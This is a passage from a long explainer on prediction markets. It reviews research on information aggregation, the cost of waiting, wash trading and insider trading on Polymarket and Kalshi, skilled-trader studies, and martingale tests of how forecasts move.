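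Estimize switched to blind forecasting for everyone in November 2015. Its average forecast beat the Wall Street average 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time afterwards for the same companies. Other changes may have contributed to the improvement. It was smallest, and not significant at the 5% level, where more than 30 people had forecast.

### What a platform should show

These results suggest that platforms should ask for a forecast before showing the crowd's, then let people revise it, and keep both versions. The revised forecast is usually the better guide for the person who made it, while the first forecasts are more useful for averaging. The gap between the two also shows how much people defer to the crowd. Estimize hid only its own users' forecasts and left the Wall Street average visible, so people forecasting blind still had a sensible starting point.

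Hiding the crowd's forecast matters most early on, when a few people can set its direction. Da and Huang found that the final Estimize average moved towards the forecasts of the most-viewed users, even though those users were no more accurate than the rest. AI models that stay close to a displayed price raise the same problem. An exchange is less able to hide the crowd's view, because traders need to see the price to trade.

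## When does a market price gather what traders know?

Traders see the price before they act, but they can make money by acting on evidence that it leaves out. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), an argument against central planning, makes the best-known case that prices put scattered knowledge to use. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without having to know why. Hayek thought the price can bring about what a single mind with everybody's information might have chosen.

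Researchers on prediction markets often cited Hayek, but Manski complained in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that they offered no formal analysis of how prices pool information. Economists have worked out some conditions under which prices do this, and they are stricter than Hayek's argument suggests.

### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Information usually takes money or time to collect. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that this rules out a perfectly informative price. If the price already reflected everything anyone could learn, a trader who did research would do no better than one who only looked at the price, so nobody would do any. But then the price would contain no information, and the first trader to do research could profit from it.

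They escape the paradox with a price that reveals only part of what informed traders know. In their model, a share's return has one part that traders can learn by paying a cost, c, and another that nobody can learn in advance. Informed traders buy on good news and push the price up. But the supply of shares also varies at random, and uninformed traders can't tell whether a high price means good news or short supply. Traders switch between paying and not paying until both do equally well. The squared correlation between the price and the learnable part, which measures how much the price reveals, is then:

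share revealed = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here a measures traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unlearnable part. If n is 1 and ac is 0.1, the price reveals 78% of the learnable part. Halving the research cost c raises this to 89%.

The randomness of supply doesn't appear in the formula. More randomness hides informed traders' orders better, which makes research more profitable, so more people do it, and the extra research cancels out the extra noise. Without any randomness, the paradox returns. The exact cancellation depends on the model's special assumptions, including bell-curve distributions and identical attitudes to risk, but it helps explain how uninformed trading can pay for informed trading instead of just adding noise.

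### The no-trade theorem

Even traders who get information for free have to find someone to trade with. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, consider risk-averse people who receive private information after making every trade they want for other reasons, such as insurance. They prove that this information alone can't lead to a trade, because anyone's willingness to take the other side of a bet is a sign that the bet is a bad one. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

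Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which two traders consider an even bet of one dollar on some event. There are five possible situations.

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of "yes" in it | What the trader backing "yes" knows | What the trader backing "no" knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 80% | A or B | A |
| B | 20% | 25% | A or B | B or C |
| C | 10% | 50% | C or D | B or C |
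| D | 20% | 75% | C or D | D or E |
| E | 25% | 20% | E | D or E |

Suppose the true situation is C. The trader backing "yes" knows that it is C or D, so gives "yes" a probability of 2/3. The trader backing "no" knows that it is B or C, and gives "no" a probability of 2/3. If neither reasons any further, they bet, and each expects to win.

More careful traders consider when the other would refuse. In A, the trader backing "no" knows that "yes" is 80% likely and refuses. So for a trader backing "yes" who knows only "A or B", an accepted bet means B, where "yes" has a 25% chance, and this trader should refuse too. By the same reasoning, the trader backing "no" refuses on knowing only "D or E". For the trader who knows only "C or D", an accepted bet therefore means C, because the other would refuse in D. In C the odds are even and there is nothing to gain, so if the traders dislike risk even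 slightly, they never bet.

The theorem allows traders to start from different probabilities, as long as they agree on what the evidence means and have had the chance to trade on their earlier differences. Milgrom and Stokey also show that the price can move to reflect everyone's information even though nobody trades, but they don't explain how it gets there. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that the model assumes all traders can calculate the right price, which removes the need for a theory of how prices form.

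Real markets therefore need people who trade for other reasons. Some are hedging a risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that others just want some "action", and that some overrate their own information. Informed traders' profits have to come from these people, because prediction markets have traditionally been zero-sum before fees and negative-sum after them, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* points out.

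An organiser can also pay traders directly for information. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which each trader may replace the current price with a new one and is paid for any improvement in the price's score. Under the Brier score, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 70% gains 0.16 if the event happens (0.25 − 0.09) and loses 0.24 if it doesn't. The organiser expects to lose money, but can cap the loss in advance. Companies including Ford and General Electric have used such markets.

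### Contracts that bring information out

Even with a subsidy, large traders might hide what they know to profit from it later. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, showed that for many contracts, called separable, this only delays the information's effect on the price. In every equilibrium, the price of a separable contract converges, as trading nears its end, to the value that someone with all the traders' information would give it. A contract is separable unless, for some common prior, every trader would value it at the same figure whatever they had privately learned, even though its true value was still uncertain.

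The proof uses an imagined outsider who knows the traders' strategies and sees every price. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled with some doubt left about the contract's value, then, because the contract is separable, at least one trader's information would justify a different value, and that trader could expect a profit from correcting the price in any late round. Passing up that profit forever would go against the trader's own interest, so no doubt can remain. Ostrovsky proved the same result for a market where other people's random orders hide those of informed traders. Both versions assume a common prior, traders who care only about expected profit, and infinitely many rounds of trading.

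Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, give an example of a price that fails to gather what traders know. A contract pays $1 if a candidate becomes president. One trader knows whether the candidate will win the Iowa caucus. The other knows whether the national result will match the Iowa result, but not what either will be. The four combinations of Iowa and national results are equally likely. Together the two traders know whether the candidate will become president. But each trader alone, whatever they have learned, gives the candidate a 50% chance, so neither wants to move the price from 50 cents and neither learns anything from the other. Neyman and Roughgarden's two experts, who each saw one of two coin tosses and had to say whether the results differed, were in the same position.

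The example depends on an exact balance. If winning Iowa raised the candidate's chances from 50% to 52%, the trader in Iowa would buy, and the analyst could work out the whole answer from that small purchase. In a real market, though, a gain of two cents may not cover the fee, and other orders could easily hide a two-cent move.

Listing a contract on the Iowa caucus solves the problem. The Iowa trader moves its price, and the analyst reads that price and trades the presidential contract. So a price may hold more information when an exchange also lists contracts on the events that lead up to the outcome. A contract for every possible combination of events would always be enough, but the American states alone can vote in more than 2⁵⁰ ways.

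### Laboratory markets

Experimenters can give each participant a known piece of evidence and see whether the price reflects all of it. In a 1988 experiment with three possible states, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder ruled out one false state for half the traders and the other false state for the rest, so the traders together had enough information to identify the true one. Prices reflected the true state when each state had its own contract, and also when a single contract paid every trader the same amount in a given state. They did not when a single contract paid different traders different amounts, presumably because a high bid could then come from a buyer with good news or from one with a larger payout.

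*Information aggregation in Arrow-Debreu markets* (Research Outreach, 2020) describes a harder puzzle set by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan. Each of three groups of traders was type X or type O. Traders saw the other two groups' types but not their own, and traded contracts on the number of X groups. If all three groups are X, everyone sees two, and nobody knows whether the answer is two or three. But if the answer were two, each X group would see only one X and would be willing to buy the contract on "one". When nobody buys that contract, the answer must be three.

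Prices reached the right answer only in later rounds, once traders had experience. Most participants still didn't know the answer when the experimenters asked them afterwards, so a few people who understood the prices seem to have been enough to correct them. These traders had repeated practice at one kind of question, which nobody gets with a one-off event.

### Costly information and vague beliefs

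Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, let traders in Ostrovsky's market buy extra evidence before each trade. If a contract pays a different amount in every possible state of the world and evidence is cheap enough, the price reaches the true value whoever the traders are and whatever they knew at the start. A small fall in the cost of evidence can be enough to guarantee this in a market that might otherwise have failed, while the average answer in a poll improves only gradually as the cost falls.

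Ordinary yes-or-no contracts don't get this guarantee, because they pay the same dollar in many states. Under Galanis and Mikhalishchev's classification, if a contract pays $1 in at least two states and nothing in at least two others, its price can fail to gather what traders know whenever information costs anything. In the presidential example, the price could also get stuck at 99 cents, if the two winning combinations have a 49.5% chance each and the two losing ones 0.5% each. Neither trader would then pay much for more evidence, because there is so little left to learn. Galanis and Mikhalishchev also cite experiments in which traders bought too much information and prices still left some of it out.

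Traders may also be unable to put an exact probability on an unfamiliar event. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) studies cautious traders who consider a range of probabilities and judge each trade by the one least favorable to it. Someone who thinks an event has between a 20% and a 50% chance will buy below 20 cents, sell above 50 cents and do nothing in between.

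This caution can stop information from reaching the price. In one of their examples, a contract pays $1 if Britain votes to leave the European Union. One trader knows that the referendum will go ahead, and the other knows that "remain" will not win, so together they know that the contract will pay. If both had exact probabilities, the first would raise the price from zero, the second would conclude that the referendum was going ahead, and the price would go to $1. But if each trader's range includes zero and the market opens at zero, neither moves the price. At any other opening price, trading would have revealed that the contract will pay.

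In Galanis and colleagues' laboratory markets, prices gathered information significantly less well when traders' beliefs were imprecise, and the opening price affected the result. They designed contracts that avoid the problem for particular arrangements of who knows what, but proved that no contract avoids it for every arrangement. Thin trading in a market on an unprecedented event could therefore mean that traders' beliefs are imprecise, rather than that they agree with the price.

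### Is the price the traders' average belief?

Manski argues that a market price need not equal traders' mean belief, because a dollar buys more of the cheaper contract. At a price of 75 cents, a dollar buys 1.33 "yes" contracts or 4 "no" contracts. Traders must hold equal numbers of each, so three times as much money has to be on "yes". If traders stake their whole budgets and budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price equals the share of traders who think the probability is higher than the price. In 2002, a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003 traded at 75 cents. In Manski's model, this means that 75% of traders put the chance above 75%, and that the mean belief could be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

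Few people stake everything they have. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that if traders value each doubling of their wealth equally, each stakes an amount proportional to the gap between their belief and the price. The price then equals the mean belief, weighted by wealth. With other attitudes to risk, and beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within about a point of the mean, though the gap was wider near 0 and 100%. On the eve of the 2004 American election, the contract on George W. Bush traded at 55 cents, and about 62% of people in polls thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried several distributions of belief that fitted both numbers, and each had a mean close to 55%.

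Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because the case for prediction markets is that prices predict events well, whatever the traders' average belief is. The average may not even be a desirable price, as the five forecasters with separate signals showed. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, where traders don't learn from the price, those five would leave the price at 70 cents. In Hanson's subsidised market, honest reporting by all traders is an equilibrium if the market uses the log score and the signals are independent given the outcome. If the five took turns trading there, they would move the price to about 99 cents, the right price given all their signals.

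A market price behaves like the pooled forecast rather than the average if traders learn from each other's trades. If the price only averaged forecasts based on separate evidence, it would be too close to the prior, and regressing outcomes on prices would give a slope above 1. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found a slope of 0.89 for earnings contracts, which shows no sign of this, although the slope would also be near 1 if all the traders had the same evidence.

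### The cost of waiting

All these models ignore the time that traders' money is tied up. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, the contract will pay in ten years, and traders want a return of 5% a year. A dollar in ten years is worth 1/1.05¹⁰, or 61 cents, today. A "yes" contract is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.61, or 49 cents, and a "no" contract is worth 0.2 × 0.61, or 12 cents. Traders will buy "no" only when "yes" costs more than 88 cents. If "yes" costs between 49 and 88 cents, traders can't expect a 5% annual return from buying either contract and holding it to the end, so they have no incentive to correct the price that way, even if everyone knows the chance is 80%.

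The gap exists because buying both "yes" and "no" costs a dollar today but returns a dollar only in ten years. It is 39 cents wide whatever the true probability. If an event has a 2% chance, "no" is worth buying only when "yes" costs more than 40 cents, so a price of 30 cents on an unlikely and distant event is weak evidence that any informed trader thinks it likely. Two traders will both find it worth holding opposite sides for ten years only if their probabilities differ by at least 63 percentage points. For a one-year contract, a difference of five points is enough.

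Exchanges can narrow the gap by paying interest on stakes. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to American customers with an average balance of at least $250. ForecastEx contracts, available through the broker Interactive Brokers, pay 3.13%. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on a short list of political contracts, such as those on the 2028 presidential election. The table shows roughly how each rate would affect the ten-year contract if the rate lasted.

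| Interest on stakes | Most that buyers pay for "yes" | Price of "yes" above which "no" is worth buying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 cents | 88 cents | 39 cents |
| 3.13% (ForecastEx) | 66 cents | 83 cents | 17 cents |
| 3.5% (Kalshi) | 69 cents | 83 cents | 14 cents |
| 4% (Polymarket, listed contracts) | 72 cents | 82 cents | 9 cents |

None of these rates is fixed for ten years. Kalshi adjusts its rate with the Federal Reserve's, and Polymarket pays interest from its own treasury and can change the rate at any time. Informed and uninformed traders earn the same interest, so it offsets the cost of waiting but doesn't reward research. Interest also doesn't solve the problem with a contract on human extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning "yes".

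Waiting for a payout can matter even over a few months. *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, by the trading-tools company Quantcha, compared contracts on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl, nine months away. The price was 10.5 cents on Polymarket, which paid no interest on that contract, and 8.5 cents on Kalshi. If Kalshi's price was right, someone who bought "no" on Polymarket for 89.5 cents could expect to gain two cents, but would give up about three cents of interest on government bonds.

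Traders don't have to hold a contract until it pays out. Someone who expects the price to be corrected next month can profit then, but only if other traders are willing to correct it. The longer a contract takes to pay out, the fewer people can profit by holding it to the end, and the more its price depends on what traders expect others to pay.

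## Does heavy trading show that a price is informed?

Trading volume only counts how much has changed hands, though people often take a high volume as a sign that a price combines the knowledge of a large crowd. If ten traders buy the same contract in turn over an afternoon, they add ten trades to the total, and each may have had a different reason for buying.

Some traders know something, and their orders push the price towards the truth. Others have read the same polls as everyone else and bet because they disagree about what the polls mean, though the no-trade theorem implies that careful traders would not bet on such a disagreement. A company that would suffer from a tariff may buy "yes" on that tariff as insurance, even at a price above its real probability. A market maker offers to buy at 59 cents and sell at 61, and earns two cents whenever traders accept both offers, without needing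 an opinion about the event. Some people trade with themselves, and many trade for fun. The magazine Asterisk (2026) puts sports betting at roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume.

### Wash trading

A wash trade creates volume without changing anyone's real position, usually because one person controls both accounts or the two sides are colluding. American law prohibits wash trades. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. During that time Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check users' identities. Many users also expected it to issue its own cryptocurrency and give some to active traders, a plan it confirmed in October 2025.

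In November 2024, accounts called MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 "no" shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. The market was on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. Together with a third account, they produced 57% of the shares traded in that market.

Cheap contracts make this even easier, because Polymarket counts volume in shares but displays it with a dollar sign. An account called monasa sold 12,000 shares at 0.2 cents and bought them back at 0.1 cents about 280 times in one night. These trades added 6.7 million shares to the volume, though only about $10,000 changed hands.

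Opening and closing positions quickly proves nothing, since honest market makers do it all day. Sirolly and colleagues' method relies instead on wash traders trading mostly with each other. Each account starts with a score between 0 and 1, the share of its volume that was in markets where it closed out its position at least once. The method then recalculates every score until the scores settle:

score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of its trading partners, weighted by volume

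Two accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. If a market maker also always closes positions, but the customers trade only with that market maker and hold their contracts to the end, the market maker's score falls from 1 to 2/3. If wash traders do 5% of their volume with outsiders who score 1/3, their own scores fall only to about 0.97. A trade counts as a likely wash trade if both accounts score above a cut-off. The method sets the cut-off for each market between 0.8 and 0.99 so that suspected wash traders trade as little as possible with everyone else.

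By this method, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume over the whole period looked like wash trading. The share was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October 2025.

These are estimates, because nobody outside knows who owns the accounts. The method misses some cases, including monasa's. The research firm Chaos Labs had earlier compared accounts' trading volume with their holdings, and their purchases with their sales. It estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume on the 2024 presidential market (Fortune, 2024).

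Yash Kanoria, one of Sirolly's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information to a market. It doesn't necessarily make the price worse, since a sale between two accounts at the current price doesn't change it. Outsiders sometimes intercept these trades, and the groups of accounts doing the wash trading usually lose money overall. But Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the last 24 hours, so fake volume can attract real traders.

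### Attention and accuracy

Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, asked whether the most popular Polymarket contracts were also the most informative. They took the 1,000 contracts with the highest volume between January 2024 and March 2026 and kept the 679 that had a clear yes-or-no outcome and a price from a week before the end. Each contract's attention score was the average of its ranks on volume, number of transactions and number of active accounts. Its information score was 1 minus the distance between that price and the outcome, and they counted 0.75 or more as high information.

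| | Contracts | Share of volume | Average distance from outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High attention, high information | 152 | 41.2% | 0.03 |
| High attention, low information | 19 | 22.1% | 0.55 |
| Low attention, high information | 363 | 27.0% | 0.03 |
| Low attention, low information | 145 | 9.8% | 0.55 |

Since 68% of the volume was in high-information contracts, Mancino and colleagues concluded that Polymarket mainly gathers information and only secondarily attention. But their information score mostly measures how easy the question was. A price between 25 and 75 cents can never count as high information. If a race is close and the best possible forecast is 60%, a price of 60 cents scores either 0.6 or 0.4, and both are low. The 2024 presidential election made up 79% of the volume in the group with high attention and low information. A week before the vote, the Trump contract stood at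 66.7 cents, so it scored low even though Trump won.

The score can also be high for contracts priced by uninformed traders, if most contracts resolve the same way. Suppose 20 candidates compete for a prize, and traders who know nothing about any of them price each candidate's contract at 5 cents. Nineteen of the contracts end up 0.05 from the outcome, so 95% count as high information. In Mancino and colleagues' sample, 76% of contracts counted as high information.

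Unlike with the Brier score, forecasters could also raise their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects to score 0.52 by saying 60% and 0.60 by saying 100%. Mancino and colleagues acknowledge that their "low information" group consists largely of questions that any forecaster would have found hard a week ahead.

Even taken at face value, the score doesn't clearly show whether more attention goes with more information. By number of contracts, 89% of the high-attention group and 71% of the low-attention group had high information. Weighted by dollars, the figures are 65% and 73%, because so much money was on the presidential race. All 679 contracts were also among the most heavily traded on the site, so the study has no thinly traded ones for comparison.

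The attention score may include fake traders. Mancino and colleagues checked that no single account dominated the popular contracts, and took this as a sign of broad participation. But that check would miss a group of colluding accounts, such as the about 1,200 that Sirolly and colleagues found trading for five days in a contract on whether the Denver Nuggets would win the 2025 basketball championship.

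### Does more money make a price more accurate?

Asterisk's article states the usual view that more bettors make a market more accurate. Crane and Strumpf's data on the 2024 American elections seem to support it. In the table, lower Brier scores are better.

| Kalshi contracts | Amount bought | Kalshi's Brier score | Best poll-based model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national result | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.241 |
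| Presidency, results by state | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi's lead shrinks as the amount traded falls, and eventually becomes a deficit. On the House districts it did hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%. Crane and Strumpf calculate that a trader who had followed the FiveThirtyEight model in those races would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked, before fees. But these contracts drew under $10,000 each on average, so even a well-informed trader had little to win.

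The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of trading volume, because all these races ended on the same night and the district contracts had been open for only six days. Crane and Strumpf say they can't separate the effect of thin trading from that of a bad week. Popular races also attract more polls, news and research, so a heavily traded contract may be accurate for reasons unrelated to trading.

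Decker found that markets with more money were not generally more accurate, and looked for a way to isolate the effect of money. Suppose two Polymarket traders take opposite sides of an even bet on the 2024 election. One also trades on New York's weather and the other on the Cleveland Cavaliers. The winner will probably bet some of the winnings on their usual topic, so luck in the election determines whether the extra money goes to weather or basketball markets. Decker could follow this because each Polymarket account's trades are public.

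Some markets have more regular traders with large bets elsewhere, so they tend to receive more money from those bets regardless of luck. Decker therefore simulated the bets' outcomes many times, calculated how much each market would receive on average, and subtracted that from what it actually received, leaving only the part due to luck. This extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run.

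The experiment shows what happens when existing traders get richer by chance. They bring no new evidence, so there is no reason for a good price to move. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a market is reliably large. Decker thinks people who expect a bigger market will probably invest in better forecasts, and chance gains among existing traders would not test that. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, extra uninformed trading attracts more research, but only enough to cancel out the noise it adds.

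In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) studied short-term contracts on sports and financial events on the exchange TradeSports. Prices in more liquid markets, which have more offers to trade near the current price, were no closer to the outcomes and sometimes further away. Tetlock suggests that people who leave standing offers don't realise that better-informed traders will accept them. Suppose many people have offered to sell contracts at 40 cents that a team will win, and then a goal raises the team's chances to 60%. Informed traders buy at 40 cents until the offers run out. The more offers there are, the more contracts trade and the longer the price stays wrong.

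Clinton and Huang, in a study described on the political science website Good Authority, found that the national presidential markets were relatively accurate but less efficient than other markets, including niche ones. Prices in the presidential markets often jumped on news and then partly reversed.

### A skilled minority

Volume also doesn't show who is trading. *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that traded about $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, about 3% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices to the right level.

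The hard part was telling skill from luck. Someone choosing sides at random who buys 20 contracts at 50 cents will win 14 or more about 6% of the time, but would practically never win 140 out of 200. The researchers simulated each account's trading 10,000 times with chance in place of judgement, and called an account skilled if its real record was too good to be luck. *Wisdom of a Few?*, LeCompte's summary for investors, reports that 3.1% of accounts were skilled traders and 0.1% were market makers. The rest were winners and losers whose results could be luck, and traders who lost too consistently for luck to explain.

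Profit alone was a poor guide to skill. Only 12% of the biggest winners beat the simulations, since one large bet on an election can make a fortune without showing skill. About 60% of the "lucky winners" lost money on a separate set of events.

The 3.1% figure alone doesn't establish that anybody has skill. A test that wrongly passes 2.5% of unskilled accounts would pass about 43,000 of 1.72 million even if none had skill, and the group classified as skilled has about 53,000. The better evidence of skill is that 44% of the accounts that passed in one sample passed again in another, which lucky accounts would rarely do. In a parallel test of actively managed mutual funds, only about 10% of those that passed once passed again.

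The skilled accounts' orders also predicted the next price changes and the final outcomes, and prices were closer to the outcome when these accounts made up a larger share of the trading. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, concludes that the majority of traders supply most of the volume but don't improve accuracy, and that their losses pay the informed minority.

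This weakens the case for the wisdom of crowds less than it seems to. Fifty-three thousand accounts are still a crowd, and a price that combines what they know can contain far more information than any one of them has. They also need the other 97% to trade with. The percentages are uncertain because one person can open many accounts, and wash traders' spare accounts would make the unskilled majority look bigger than it is. Skilled traders also don't necessarily have private information. Gomez-Cram notes that the skilled accounts react to news the moment it arrives, which earns money from public information too.

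Crane and Strumpf found trading even more concentrated on Kalshi. Accounts with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users in the 2024 election markets, a few hundred people, and made up 79% of the volume. As critics had objected, the traders didn't resemble the electorate. About 86% were men, half were under 30, and the average dollar came from an area that voted 28% Republican. If traders had backed their neighbors' candidate, the price would have favored Kamala Harris, but it favored Trump.

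People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56% of it. Casual traders in Republican areas put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republicans than those in Democratic areas did. Among traders with more than 100 trades, there was no gap. This suggests that an unrepresentative crowd can produce an unbiased price if the people who trade most care about profit. On PredictIt, where nobody could stake more than $850 on a contract, positions in 2016 followed traders' registered party more closely.

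The zero gap may also arise because about four-fifths of these frequent traders' volume came from people who held both sides of a contract and may have had no opinion about the election. Frequent traders who mostly took one side still showed a gap of about 5 points. They were also on the winning side overall, but one election isn't enough to tell whether they were skilled or lucky.

### Large trades

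In standard models of markets, large orders tend to come from traders with better information, so prices should be more reliable when trades are large. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) tested this on 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket by comparing the price of each trade with the outcome. The test is a regression in log odds, in which calibrated prices give a slope of 1 and prices too close to 50% give a slope above 1.

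For political contracts on Kalshi, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Leaving aside any general tilt towards "yes" or "no", a price of 70 cents would mean about a 73% chance in a single-contract trade and an 81% chance in a large one. The prices of large trades were therefore less accurate as probabilities. Large trades also happened closer to the event than small ones, so a longer wait for a payout can't explain the difference.

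Le treats this as a description, not as proof that large traders pull prices in the wrong direction. Kalshi's political trades come from only 850 separate events, which leaves a wide margin of error. On Polymarket the difference was smaller and disappeared once Le accounted for many trades being on the same contract. There was no clear difference in sports.

Politics had by far the worst calibration of the six subjects on Kalshi, but also the highest resolution, at 0.147 compared with 0.057 to 0.087 for the other five. Readers can therefore learn a lot from political prices after correcting them, as they could with the overconfident forecaster's probabilities.

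### When nobody corrects the crowd

A reader can't make that kind of correction if the traders don't have the information. Manifold users often open markets on their own goals, such as finishing a thesis draft or going to the gym three times in a week. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared 6,150 of these "Will I ...?" markets with markets on outside events. The goals came true 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. For outside events, the gap was 0.9 points.

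Markets on personal goals were overpriced within a day of trading, even when the person with the goal never traded. Strangers' bets should have reduced this error, since psychologists have found that people are too optimistic about their own plans and that observers are less so. Early traders moved prices on outside events down towards the base rate, but hardly did so on personal goals. Markets on things the person would not want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced.

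Prices corrected late, and people trading on their own goals supplied 38% of the eventual movement towards the outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. Other traders knew what the goal was but couldn't see the person's progress. Because prices didn't distinguish the goals people would reach from those they wouldn't, adjusting them for the usual overoptimism improved later forecasts by only 1.5%.

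These markets were also small, typically with nine traders besides the creator, and they used play money. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on Manifold in which random trades moved prices for weeks, with a larger effect in markets with fewer traders. A shared mistake can remain in a price if few people know better, and more trading by people with the same optimism would not have corrected it.

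### Insider trading

A few small orders can carry a lot of information. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Mitts and Ofir report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million on a contract that paid out if the United States struck by that date. One of them placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news, when the price was 17 cents.

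Mitts and Ofir screened over 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for trades like these. They scored each account in each market on its profit, its timing, whether it bet in only one direction, and how large its bet was compared with other people's bets and its own usual ones. The 210,718 suspicious cases won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than expected. The win rate is partly a result of the method, because the screen selected for profit. It was far outside the range Mitts and Ofir got from simulating random chance, but they can't rule out coincidence or see the traders' other bets.

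The paper on skilled traders also examined 1,950 suspected insider accounts, which opened shortly before one event and went quiet after it. According to crypto.news, they moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did. But their trading was too concentrated in particular events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy. Insiders seeking a profit also have reason to wait and to hide. The price was 17 cents just over an hour before news of the attack, which suggests that little of their knowledge may reach the public in time to be useful.

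### What to check besides volume

Open interest, the value of all contracts that traders still hold, is a simple alternative to volume. Passing the same shares back and forth doesn't increase it. Open interest is harder to fake because doing so ties up money, but it can be done. Sirolly and colleagues describe two linked accounts that bought 33,970 shares on opposite sides of a baseball game and held them to the end.

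Knowing who trades is even more useful. Outsiders can follow each account on Polymarket, but Kalshi's public trade records don't identify traders. Crane and Strumpf could do their study only because Kalshi gave them anonymised data. An account's record on earlier, separate events shows whether its orders deserve attention, whereas its total profit may come from one big bet.

Researchers can also test whether trades predict later price changes, but they first need to know which side started each trade, which is easy to get wrong. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) uses Polymarket's blockchain records to identify that side for trades over twelve days in 2026. Five minutes after a trade, the price had moved an average of 0.69 cents in the direction of whoever started it. Guessing the direction from the last price change, a common shortcut, instead gave an average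 move of 0.37 cents the other way. Dubach warns that even the correct figure doesn't establish that traders had private information.

The timing of price changes helps distinguish private information from a quick reaction to public news. If a price jumps immediately after an announcement and stays there, traders are paying attention to public information. If it tends to move in the right direction before announcements, some traders probably know more than the public. Comparing exchanges can show where new information arrives first. Ng and colleagues, whose work Dubach cites, found that Polymarket's prices led Kalshi's in politics and entertainment, while Kalshi's led in sports.

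These checks work best when contracts pay out often. For an event many years away, researchers can test whether today's orders predict next month's price, but they can't yet tell whether that price will be more accurate than today's.

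## Does a forecast that keeps moving show learning or noise?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050, but the forecast may change many times before then. Those changes may reflect new evidence or only noise, and probability theory offers a way to check without waiting for the outcome.

A rational forecaster's probability has no predictable drift. Someone who says 60% today but expects to say 70% next week should already say 70%. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give next, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a forecaster at 50% who is about to see a signal that is right 70% of the time will move to 70% or 30% with equal chances, so the average stays at 50%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

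A rational forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within a fixed ten-year period starts at 40%. After a quiet year, which is 95% likely, that chance falls to 37%. Otherwise the event happens and the probability jumps to 100%. Weighted by their likelihood, these two outcomes average out to the original 40%.

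### How far should a forecast move?

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test that needs only the forecasts. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, and which is also the Brier score that a calibrated forecaster expects. For a change from p to q:

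(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed before the change, and p − q averages zero because a rational forecast has no drift. Movement and the fall in uncertainty must therefore be equal on average, over one change or many. No uncertainty remains once the question is settled, so total movement should average p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

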